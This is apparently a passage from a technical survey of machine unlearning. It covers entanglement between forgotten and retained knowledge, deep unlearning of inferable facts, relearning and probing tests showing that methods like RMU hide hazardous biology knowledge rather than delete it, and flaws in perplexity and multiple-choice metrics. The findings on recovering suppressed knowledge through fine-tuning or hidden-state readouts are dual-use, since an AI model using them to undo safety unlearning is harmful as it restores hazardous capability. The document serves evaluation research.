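- Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains only on retain text, with an objective that favours moving the weights far from their original values. The model forgets whatever the retain text does not protect.
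- RMU scrambles the activations on biology text.

The comparison uses the rise in retain loss when the loss on biology has risen by 0.4. If the loss is in nats, a rise of 0.4 multiplies perplexity on biology by 1.49. The table shows how many times larger the rise in retain loss was for the model without SGTM than for the most separated models.

| Method | Cost ratio on retain text | Cost ratio on adjacent subjects |
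|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 | about 4 |
| WDR | about 1.3, with overlapping errors | same order of models, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | about 4 | no clear order |

Performance fell more on adjacent subjects, such as medicine, than on the retain text, because these subjects are closest to biology and none of the methods trained on them. RMU's performance drops on these subjects may be too small to rank the models.

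Under WGA, the models fell into the same two groups by retain cost as by measured separation. This is better evidence of a link between the two than a steady trend would be, since many properties of a model could change steadily with the amount of SGTM. Under RMU, there was one exception, the model with 20% SGTM, which did about as well as the separated models.

Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone, because a different training procedure may also change other properties of a model. One likely candidate is where the model stores biology knowledge, because SGTM gathers it into a few weights. An unlearning method might benefit from that concentration rather than from lower entanglement. The experiment also has only one model for each amount of SGTM, although each unlearning setting was run five times.

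Switching from WDR to RMU reduced the damage to retained knowledge far more than separating the subjects did, at least if RMU's scrambling counts as removal. RMU's damage was on a scale about a hundred times smaller than WDR's.

A method can also protect closely related knowledge directly. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) presents a method that first unlearns the target while preserving accuracy on the less related retain examples, then restores accuracy on the strongly related ones. In tests on images and on safety-related language tasks, it kept more accuracy and forgot more reliably than earlier methods.

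### How far the damage spreads

Entanglement should make unlearning hurt nearby subjects more than distant ones. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, tested this with Wikipedia passages that they sorted by topic into ten clusters. They drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster, unlearned each of the 100 sets separately, and measured the damage at three levels:

- L1 is the forget set itself, where damage is the aim.
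- L2 is other passages from the same cluster.
- L3 is passages from the other nine clusters.

They used two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and three unlearning methods. On average, perplexity rose most at L1 and least at L3 in all six combinations. They also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages for one combination, Llama with gradient ascent:

| Level | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Fall (points) |
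|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 | 9.3 |
| L2 | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
| L3 | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

Accuracy on the same topic fell only 0.7 points more than accuracy on unrelated topics. If the fall at L3 is general damage that affects all subjects equally, such damage explains about four fifths of the fall at L2, and closeness to the target explains the rest. Heavy general damage is unsurprising because gradient ascent has no retain objective. The two gentler methods, NPO and UNDIAL, multiplied perplexity on the forget set by only 1.05 to 1.65.

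Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. For a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$, they predicted

$$\rho = \frac{\ln(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\ln(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})}$$

A value of 0 means that unlearning did not reduce performance on the evaluation set, and a value of 1 means that it reduced performance there as much as on the forget set. For gradient ascent on Llama, the table's averages give about 0.78 for L2 and 0.52 for L3.

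The best single predictor of the damage was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets, computed by a separate small model that turns text into vectors. For Llama, predictions from these averages alone had a rank correlation with the actual damage of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. Using a full set of 80 features raised the first two to 0.54 and 0.56 but did not improve the predictions for UNDIAL. Elsewhere in the paper, the correlation for UNDIAL is 0.86 to 0.90 under what appears to be the same test, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

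Damage also fades with distance when the target is hazardous biology. *RippleBench* (2025) measures the accuracy of versions of Llama 3 at increasing distances from the WMDP biology topics. Every unlearning method lowered accuracy near the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered further away. But accuracy fell much less on questions right next to the WMDP ones than on the WMDP questions themselves, even when the neighbouring questions covered the same topic in different words. A method that does little damage to neighbouring questions may therefore have suppressed particular answers and left most knowledge of the subject intact.

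### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose a model unlearns that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. Anyone with those two facts can deduce the unlearned one. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a fact deeply unlearned only if nobody could use a given set of logical rules to deduce it from the facts the model retains.

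To block the deduction, a method must remove at least one premise from every possible chain, including chains that lead to the premises themselves. A minimal deep unlearning set does this with no fact to spare. Several such sets usually exist, since forgetting either Wyatt's father or Camila's husband would break the chain above. If $K$ is everything the model knew, $U$ is what it forgot and $U^*$ is the minimal set that $U$ covers best, the two scores are

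$$\text{recall} = \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

Recall measures how much of the necessary removal took place, and accuracy measures how much of everything else survived.

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces, and wrote 48 rules that connect the relationships. They fine-tuned four models on these facts and then tried to unlearn 55 of the relationships, one at a time, with four methods. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Among results with recall of at least 0.8, the highest accuracy was 0.77, from gradient ascent on Llama2-7B. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little loss of accuracy, so most of the loss came from also having to remove facts that imply the target.

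Only a small part of that damage was logically necessary. A minimal set can contain more than ten facts, but an accuracy of 0.77 means that the model lost about 160 of its roughly 700 other facts. Most of the extra losses were among facts close to the target. With gradient ascent on the two larger models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 on biographical facts and fell to about 0.6 on family relationships.

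Deep unlearning comes closer than other kinds of unlearning to suppressing an inference, because it targets a conclusion that still follows from other knowledge rather than just what the model can recall. BERT's later layers posed a similar problem when they rebuilt part-of-speech information that had been erased. A developer could try to remove the rule instead of the premises, but a model that no longer connected fathers, wives and children would fail on every other family too. Removing premises does less harm, although it deletes true facts that are useful for other purposes. The deep unlearning test is stricter than checking whether the model draws the conclusion, because a model also fails if its user could draw it.

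Later work tested knowledge that models already had instead of invented families. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) extracted networks of related facts from models and used other language models to judge whether the target could still be inferred. It concluded that evaluations that ignore these connections overestimate how well unlearning works. *GONE* (2026) built a test from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. The test checks whether the target leaks through chains of facts and whether unlearning damages unrelated facts about the same entity.

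Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to limit the loss of other knowledge by choosing carefully which premises to remove. Their method, DUMIC, searches a model for chains of facts that support a target fact, then finds the set of facts that breaks every chain and in which the model has the least total confidence. For example, the model can deduce that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because they have the same father or because they have the same mother. These two chains contain four facts, but removing the two about Ron's parents breaks both chains.

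The experiment used five methods to unlearn 100 facts about Harry Potter characters from each of two models. The table averages the published results over the methods. A chain of facts scores 1 if the model gets any of them wrong after unlearning. Otherwise, its score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact. "Nearby facts" is the share of related questions that the model answers as it did before unlearning, and "reasoning" is the score on the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks.

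| Model | Facts to unlearn | Chains broken | Nearby facts | MMLU | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| | Targets only | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.815 | 0.892 |
| | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.814 | 0.888 |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.812 | 0.879 |
| Gemma4-31B | None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.760 | 0.814 |
| | Targets only | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.752 | 0.759 |
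| | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.749 | 0.696 |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.740 | 0.295 |

Compared with unlearning the targets alone, the least damaging cut lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 points for Qwen and 0.3 for Gemma. The main losses were a further 10 points on nearby facts for Qwen and 6 points on reasoning for Gemma. Entanglement also contributed to the disruption in Qwen, where unlearning only the targets already disrupted most of the chains.

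The averages in Gemma's last row obscure large differences between methods. Unlearning all the supporting facts with gradient ascent or NPO, both without a retain objective, reduced scores on nearby facts and reasoning to zero, though MMLU fell by less than 3 points. SimNPO kept 0.79 and 0.71 on the same task, so removing those facts did not have to cause such a large loss.

The approach also becomes less effective as the number of targets grows. On Qwen, the average score for broken chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang, Niu and colleagues suggest that their search may have missed more of the chains behind the added targets.

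### A lower bound for image models

Careful choices can reduce the damage, but entanglement might still set a minimum. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) derive such a minimum for diffusion models, which turn a text prompt into an image by removing noise step by step. They treat a concept such as "horse" as a region of activation space, consisting of the activations that all horse-producing prompts give at one layer and one step. After every concept's region is slightly enlarged, the entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the horse region that also lies in the regions of other concepts.

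The argument has three steps:

1. Before erasure, a prompt in the horse region produces a horse. Afterwards, the probability of a horse must be at most ε for every prompt.
2. Suppose this probability can change by at most L for each unit of distance that the activations move. Erasure must then move every activation in the region by at least (1 − ε)/L.
3. Prompts for other concepts, such as "donkey", have activations in the overlap, so their activations must move too.

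If γ is the average distance moved by the activations for all other concepts, the result is

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

If κ is above zero, no method can achieve both ε = 0 and γ = 0. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the estimate of κ is 0.81 for "horse" and 0.27 for "castle". With ε = 0.05 and a measured L of 0.174, the minimum movement is 4.4 for "horse" and 1.5 for "castle".

One of the proof's strong assumptions is that erasure moves every activation in the enlarged region by the full minimum distance, including those that represent only donkeys. The bound would not apply to an edit precise enough to separate those activations from the ones it targets.

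The proof also assumes that the share of other concepts' prompts falling in the overlap is at least κ, but κ is a share of the horse region. The experiments use a vocabulary of 65 concepts, and seven of them account for essentially all the overlap with "horse". If each of the other 64 concepts contributes equally many prompts, those seven supply only 11%, so the share cannot be 81%. The inequality is more plausible if γ averages over the neighbours alone. For all concepts together, the true share would have to replace κ, which gives a much lower minimum, but still above zero.

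The bound also limits movement in activation space, not damage to images. L caps how much an image can change when the activations move but sets no minimum, so the activations for "donkey" could move and still produce a good image of a donkey.

The experiments therefore matter more than the proof. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ran thirteen methods on five concepts and scored the images with a classifier. Averaged over the concepts, no method removed the target from more than 90% of images while preserving more than 80% of the model's accuracy on neighbouring concepts. TRUST came closest, removing 94.2% and preserving 76.4%. UCE preserved 88.6% but removed 80.6%, while STEREO removed 99.8% but preserved 18.0%.

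Methods did better on individual concepts with little overlap. Two methods passed both thresholds on "castle", and one passed both on "snake", where κ is 0.37. No method passed both on any concept with κ of 0.52 or more.

STEREO's effect on activations fits the formula well. It moved the activations of "castle"'s neighbours by 75.9 on average and those of "dog"'s neighbours, where κ is 0.89, by 257.0. Solving the formula for L gives nearly the same value for all five concepts, with a spread of 7.8%, compared with 24% to 57% for four other methods. However, every concept except "castle" is an animal with κ between 0.77 and 0.89, so the fit is mostly a comparison between animals and one kind of building.

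A further test covered five concepts with more varied overlap. Averaged over four methods, neighbour preservation fell steadily as κ rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. It varied by 70 points across the thirteen methods in the main test. As with the Wikipedia models, the method made more difference than the overlap. On "dog", AdvUnlearn removed 96% of the images and preserved 63% of the accuracy on neighbours, while STEREO removed all of the images and preserved 2% of the accuracy, so most of STEREO's damage was avoidable.

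### A fact about the world or about training?

Logical overlap exists however a model is trained, because some facts imply others. The same conclusions follow from Wyatt's father being Camila's husband whatever the training method. Some overlap between texts is also unavoidable, because knowing biology helps predict articles about medicine. Filtered models, which were trained without text on a subject, give a rough measure of this textual overlap, since a model cannot become entangled with a subject it never learned. On unrelated text, the filtered models' loss differed from an unfiltered model's by only a few thousandths of a nat, so shared information can explain very little damage there.

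The embedding distances in *PreUnlearn* depend only on the texts, yet they helped predict the damage from unlearning in both Llama and Qwen. This suggests that wanted and unwanted knowledge become entangled in similar ways in models trained by different companies. It doesn't show that this is inevitable, because ordinary training might just tend to place similar texts close together.

The six Wikipedia models are the best evidence that how a model is trained affects how much unlearning damages it. They all learned from the same articles, but WGA and RMU damaged the ordinary model about four times as much as the most separated ones. If entanglement caused the whole difference, about three quarters of the damage to the ordinary model came from how it was trained. Separation also seems to have a drawback, since Shilov and colleagues measured a 6% slowdown with SGTM.

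Results from image models suggest the same pattern, though less clearly. The estimated overlap for "castle" is 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in SDXL, a later model. But measuring v1.4 at an earlier denoising step gives 0.77, so the difference between the models may be partly due to which step was measured. The ranking of concepts by overlap is more stable than the individual values.

Unlearning a fact in one language need not remove the same fact in another. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, on facts about fictional authors in ten languages, then made it unlearn the facts about two of them in one language at a time. The model mostly forgot them only in that language, though some forgetting spread between pairs such as English and French. It may have stored the translations separately because it learned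 them separately in fine-tuning, and facts from pretraining might behave differently.

The side effects spread more widely than the forgetting. Average perplexity on ordinary web text in the ten languages rose by 0.55 after unlearning in English and by 1.44 after unlearning in Farsi. In four of the ten cases, perplexity rose most in a language other than the one used for unlearning. Unlearning in English, for example, raised it most in Indonesian.

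## Incomplete removal and the costs it hides

Suppose a developer tries to remove virology from a model by unlearning, and its MMLU score drops by only one point. The drop may be small because virology contributes little to the other subjects, or because the model still has its knowledge of virology and uses it. RMU makes the second explanation plausible, because it keeps the activations on retain text as they were. A news article about vaccination that doesn't resemble the forget text passes through the network as before, so the model can still use everything it learned about viruses to predict the next word, and the retain loss stays low.

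In the theory, each bit of information that an eraser leaves behind lowers the minimum cost by one bit. If enough remains, the minimum is zero, and a low measured cost is no evidence that complete removal would also have a low cost.

### Where the information can remain

After a removal, the information may still be in the representations, in a form that linear classifiers miss. It may be somewhere in the model without reaching the output. Or it may be absent from the weights, so that nobody could recover it from the model. Only in this last case do the measured changes in perplexity and benchmark scores show the effect of removing the information.

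LEACE protects only against linear classifiers. According to He and colleagues, this protection holds on the sample used to fit the eraser but not automatically on new data. LEACE makes the class averages equal, but a linear score can still rank one class above the other most of the time. For example, if a score is 0 for every noun, −1 for three out of four verbs and 3 for the fourth, both classes average 0, but a random noun outscores a random verb 75% of the time.

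Erasers trained against nonlinear classifiers remove more of the concept, but according to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), they often leave part of it in place. That paper instead trains one network to produce a code that is independent of the concept, and a second to rebuild the original vector from the code and the concept. If the code were fully independent and the reconstruction exact, the collateral cost would be zero, and any rise in the best achievable loss would be concept cost.

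Akbari and colleagues avoid the confound in another way. They record task performance throughout the erasure, as a curve against how much of the concept remains. Two erasers can then be compared after removing the same amount of the concept.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what it means for a fact to be absent from the weights. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the training text would have given that year, and the weights after ordinary training would have been slightly different. After successful unlearning, they should not differ predictably. If θ is the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning and A the answer, the condition is

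$$I(U(\theta);A) = 0$$

The definition only makes sense for answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly, because it would take many training runs on alternative histories. Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test:

1. Choose facts that are independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Divide them at random into two groups, T and V, and train the unlearned model on T.
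4. Test the model on V.

Training on T can only undo a general suppression of this kind of answer. It cannot teach the model the facts in V, so if accuracy on V rises well above chance, the answers must already have been in the weights.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and harmless facts. One set contained 20th-century events and their years, such as the release of Pac-Man in 1980. Another used MMLU questions, sorted into ten categories with little in common. A third paired invented people with random birth years, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for testing, so that a method could not succeed by suppressing one format.

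They also checked the test itself. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They then built a model in which the facts were certainly still present. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Unlearning cut accuracy on those birthdays from about 98% to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%.

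### The recovery rate

The result of the test is the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after training on T}}$$

Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on sentences stating wrong answers. They tuned each one so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by at most 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method, so most of the information had been hidden rather than removed.

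The recovery rate does not subtract chance accuracy, so it overstates how much knowledge was recovered. If the original model scored 80% on V, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, or 83% of the original's above-chance accuracy. A model that had completely lost the facts would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31%.

RMU's recovery rate was also high for the invented birthdays, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%, about what complete removal would give. These two methods apparently did remove the facts, with little loss in general performance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

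*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, gives a reason why such tests may also understate the harm unlearning does to a model's other abilities. Knowledge added by fine-tuning can always be removed without harming the original abilities, because the weights from before fine-tuning have those abilities and lack the added knowledge. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier version, and the paper proves that, under its assumptions, removing it always causes some loss. Across eight unlearning methods, the models also forgot pretrained knowledge more slowly on average than fine-tuned knowledge. The small losses measured on benchmarks of fictional authors may therefore not carry over to pretrained knowledge such as virology.

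A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, recovering the facts in T would not help recover those in V. The test also requires independent facts, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

### Was the retain objective to blame?

The retain objective penalises changes that hurt other text, so it might prevent these methods from removing more. If so, a developer could get real removal by accepting more damage, and the low measured damage would only reflect cautious settings.

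Deeb and Roger tested this by running RMU on the historical dates with different weights on the retain objective. Even when the weight was so low that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, accuracy on the dates was still high after retraining. They could often recover the answers even with no retain objective.

The retain objective was therefore not the main obstacle. The experiment also shows that a model can lose most of its measured general ability and still have the dates in its weights, so a large loss does not prove removal.

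### Why linear probes found almost nothing

These results seem to contradict the probe results in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of their unlearned models, and the probes chose the right answers only slightly more often than chance. From this they concluded that their method, CUT, did more than mask the knowledge. Deeb and Roger applied their test to the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU, CUT's successor, and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

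Both findings can be true, because a probe reads activations and the facts are stored in the weights. Suppose an early layer identifies the event in a question and a later layer supplies the year. If unlearning makes the early layer output the same meaningless vector for every event, the later activations no longer depend on the event, so no probe could read the year from them. But the weights that link Pac-Man to 1980 have not changed. CUT and RMU come close to this, since they train only three layers and aim to scramble those layers' outputs on forget text.

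### How much the hidden states leak

Real scrambling is less thorough than in this example. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) studied what remains in the activations. Their paper, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, shares its main title with the 2025 work on networks of related facts.

Their theory considers one direction v in the final representation R, along which different answers A have different average positions μ_A. The positions vary around these averages with variance τ². Let ε be the most that a step of length 1 along v can change any token's score, ignoring changes that are the same for all tokens, since the softmax cancels those. With X for the text so far and Ŷ for the token the model produces, the two bounds are

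$$I(A;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_A)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(A;\hat{Y}\mid X) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_A)$$

N is the entropy power, which equals the variance if μ_A has a normal distribution. If that variance is 9 and τ² is 1, the representation has at least 1.15 nats of information about the answer. If ε is 0.01, at most 0.0009 nats reach the output. An unlearning method can make ε arbitrarily small by changing the output layer, without changing the lower bound on the information in the representation.

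The proof has two weaknesses. If there are only finitely many possible answers, as in a multiple-choice test, the entropy power is zero and the first bound guarantees only that the information is not negative. The second bound assumes random variation in R that is independent of the text so far, but in an ordinary network, the text determines R completely. Given the text, the output therefore provides no further information about the answer, even in a model that gets every question right. This quantity therefore cannot measure suppression.

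A classifier can recover an answer that the model's own output doesn't reflect, and showing this requires neither bound. Suppose R lies at +3 or −3 along v, depending on a yes-or-no answer, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses this direction is right 99.9% of the time. If the output layer gives the direction no weight, and no other direction depends on the answer, the model's own output predicts the answer no better than guessing.

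For each layer of an unlearned model, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer to generate the answers to 80% of the forget questions, then tested it on the other 20%. When asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a party for Elton John, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the new output layer reading layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005.

On news articles, facts about fictional authors and WMDP biology, most unlearned models kept more of the forgotten material in their hidden states than appeared in their output. RMU scored lower than NPO and SimNPO on the WMDP multiple-choice questions, yet more could be recovered from its hidden states. The new output layer is no more complex than the probes that Li and colleagues used, but it has to produce the words of the answer instead of picking one of four letters. Ravfogel and colleagues had already shown that an output layer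 with many classes can reveal what simpler classifiers miss. Some of the recovered answers may be guesses, since the training and test questions sometimes concern the same author or article, and probing a model that had never seen the material would show how many.

The next table gives Llama 2 7B's results on the news articles. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. PARS, the paper's own method, adds an objective that makes it hard for the new output layers to recover the text. "Best of 64" is the score of the most revealing of 64 sampled answers.

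| Method | Verbatim recall | Forgotten facts | Best of 64 | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | 96.4 | 55.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 41.8 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 47.1 | 92.0 | 40.3 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 40.1 | 80.6 | 41.7 |

NPO almost eliminated verbatim recall, but the most revealing of 64 sampled answers still disclosed nearly as much as before. Repeated sampling recovered less after PARS, though a score of 80.6 is still far from complete removal. PARS scored almost the same as NPO on retained facts, so the additional removal caused no visible further loss. All four methods, however, lowered the retained score by about a quarter.

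### Entanglement and what survives

Some facts are more likely to survive than others. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether a fact's connections to other facts predict this. They asked four models about Harry Potter and about US senators, and scored every prompt by the people, places and things it names:

$$\text{score} = \sum_n f_n \times 0.85^{h_n}$$

Here f_n is how often the prompt names item n, and h_n is the number of links between n and the nearest prominent figure in a network of items that occur together. A prompt that names one prominent character and one item two links away scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

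Before unlearning, models answered high-scoring prompts correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Unlearning by training the model to give generic continuations weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs reversed them, to between −0.14 and −0.25. Shah and colleagues conclude that training on generic continuations only suppresses the output, while gradient ascent disrupts the underlying knowledge and comes closer to real erasure.

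Another of their experiments casts doubt on this. They rewrote high-scoring prompts to lower the score without changing what they asked, and the share of correct answers after gradient ascent rose from 37% to 62%. The model could not have answered if the facts had been gone. A simpler explanation is that the score mostly reflects how many familiar names a prompt contains, and that gradient ascent taught the models to answer incorrectly when those names appear. If so, both methods suppress the output, but different prompts trigger the suppression.

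### Reading the low costs again

Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and measured how much biology text each needed to regain the baseline's loss on biology. The model unlearned with RMU needed about 13 million tokens, while those trained with SGTM or strict filtering needed 92 million each. The RMU model relearned about seven times faster than the strictly filtered model, which had never trained on biology articles, so RMU probably left much of the biology knowledge in place.

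The lowest MMLU losses reported for CUT and RMU, about 1 to 4 points, are therefore fair estimates of the accuracy lost by suppressing hazardous answers, but not of the accuracy that would be lost by deleting the knowledge. Suppression may be all a developer needs if users can't change the weights. Systems such as ARIA leave the weights alone and refuse certain questions, so none of their loss comes from deletion.

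Scaling up the measured losses would not correct for incomplete removal. If a method removed a sixth of the knowledge and lowered MMLU by 1.5 points, complete removal would not necessarily lower it by 9. Most of the 1.5 points may come from scrambled activations on harmless questions, which a cleaner deletion would avoid. Complete removal could therefore lower MMLU by more or less than the measured 1.5 points.

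Comparisons between methods have the same problem, because equal loss on the forget set does not establish equal removal. In the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, RMU did far less damage to performance on other text than WDR at equal loss on biology. But WDR, which moves the weights far from their original values, may delete knowledge that RMU only hides, and this could account for part of the difference in damage.

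### When the knowledge was never there

Filtering the training data avoids this uncertainty. If a fact appears only in documents that the filter discards, and nobody could infer it from the rest, the weights cannot depend on it. The model then meets Deeb and Roger's definition without any unlearning. Real filters miss some documents, so this holds only approximately.

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained allow a direct comparison between filtering and suppression. Circuit breaking, the unlearning method they used, lowered MMLU about as little as filtering did, and it appeared to remove more knowledge when tested with multiple-choice questions about biological threats.

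Further training reversed that ranking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models also withstood far more training on the missing subject, up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

Filtering removed more knowledge than circuit breaking, although comparing test scores alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. Both methods lowered performance on unrelated subjects by about the same small amount. For filtering, this is evidence that a model of this size doesn't need the removed knowledge for those subjects, so suppression is unlikely to be hiding a large, unavoidable loss from complete removal. Deleting the knowledge from a finished model could still do more damage, because that model's layers have already learned to work with it.

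## What perplexity and multiple-choice scores miss

Even when a removal is complete, the usual scores can misstate how much it damaged the rest of the model. Average perplexity over many kinds of text can hide severe damage to one subject, and a few very badly predicted tokens can make mild damage look severe. Multiple-choice scores also depend on shortcuts and on the model's tendency to pick certain answer letters, which have nothing to do with knowledge.

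### How averages dilute damage

Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia data on which Shilov and colleagues trained their models. If a removal raises the loss on biology by 0.4 nats and changes nothing else, the average loss over all of Wikipedia rises by

$$0.037 \times 0.4 = 0.0148 \text{ nats}$$

Perplexity rises by 49% on biology but by only 1.5% overall, which is a 0.015-nat rise in loss. A filtered model may also improve on other text if it trains on more of it. If its loss on that text falls by 0.006 nats, the overall rise shrinks to 0.009 nats.

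An average can hide damage to neighbouring subjects in the same way. Shilov and colleagues converted losses into effective compute separately for each kind of text. The table shows the share of training compute each method effectively wasted. A negative figure means the model did better than the unfiltered baseline.

| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
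| SGTM | 5–6% | 38% |
| Filter for biology only | −10% | 7% |
| Filter for biology and its neighbours | −15% | 67% |

On neighbouring subjects, the strictest filter wasted two thirds of the compute, but a test of general knowledge alone would miss this and show an improvement. The smaller figures are uncertain. Filtering out biology freed only about 4% of the training for other text, so a 10% gain suggests that the conversion can be off by several percentage points.

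The MMLU score also dilutes damage to a single subject. If a model's accuracy on computer security falls from 85% to chance, it answers 60 fewer of about 14,000 questions correctly, so its MMLU score drops by only 0.43 points. That is about the size of the score's standard error, although comparing the same questions before and after reduces the noise. A fall from 55% to chance in virology lowers the score by 0.36 points, while a fall from 60% to chance in professional law lowers it by 3.9 because law has many more questions. Weighting the 57 subjects equally would correct this imbalance, but the 60-point fall in computer security would still lower the average by only 1.1 points.

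### When a few tokens inflate the loss

The loss on a token grows without limit as the token's probability approaches zero. Suppose a removal leaves 999 of every 1,000 tokens unchanged but cuts the probability of the remaining one from 0.1 to 10⁻³⁰. The loss on that token rises from 2.3 to 69.1 nats, which raises the average loss by 0.067 nats and perplexity by 6.9%. A model whose loss rose by 0.067 nats on every token would show the same increase in perplexity.

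SGTM might leave a model that gives some biology words almost no probability in any context, because the network never trains on labelled biology text with the forget weights deleted. That would be worse than ignorance, since a simple table of word frequencies would predict those words better.

To correct for this, Shilov and colleagues used logit calibration. After training, they added a fixed bias $b_v$ to the score $z_v$ of each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary:

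$$p(v) \propto e^{z_v + b_v}$$

They chose the biases that minimised the forget loss plus 100 times the retain loss, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They calibrated the filtered models the same way to keep the comparison fair.

Suppose a technical term makes up 1% of biology tokens and never occurs elsewhere, and the damaged model always gives it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. The term then adds 0.23 nats to the biology loss. Raising its probability to 1% would remove most of this added loss, but it would also take away 1% of each retain-text token's probability, and losses on the retain text count a hundredfold. The best compromise is a probability of about 0.01%. The term then adds 0.092 nats to the biology loss, and the retain loss rises by only 0.0001 nats.

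Each bias is the same in every context, so calibration can restore a word's overall frequency but not the knowledge of when to use it. A loss that stays high after calibration is better evidence of missing knowledge, though part of it can still come from mismatch that varies with context.

Shilov and colleagues found that SGTM raised loss broadly across biology tokens, but they also measured this after calibration. Calibration had already reduced the most extreme losses, so the result doesn't show how much those losses contributed to the raw average.

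### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model that has lost all its biology knowledge could use cues like this to score well above the 25% expected from random guessing. A score of 25% might mean that unlearning has also disrupted the model's ability to read the options.

Unlearning can also leave a model strongly biased toward one answer letter. One Gemma model answered "A" to 62% of questions after RMU. If each letter is correct equally often, such a model can't score above 63%, however much knowledge it retains, because its "A" answers can be right on at most 25% of questions and its other answers on at most 38%. Testing each question with the options in several orders exposes this bias.

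O'Brien and colleagues used two versions of the biology test that limit these problems. The robust version drops questions that other models could answer from the options alone, keeping 868. It still labels the options with letters, so a preference for one letter can distort the score. In the cloze version, the model sees no letters or list of options, so it can't favour "A" or eliminate options by comparing them.

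Answer length still matters in the cloze version. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.1 per token has a total probability of 0.01, while a six-token answer with 0.4 per token has a total of about 0.004. The short answer has the higher total but the lower average per token, so the result can depend on how the test adjusts for length. A fall to chance would also be a smaller drop on the cloze version, where the unfiltered model scored 11 points above chance, compared with 18 on the robust version.

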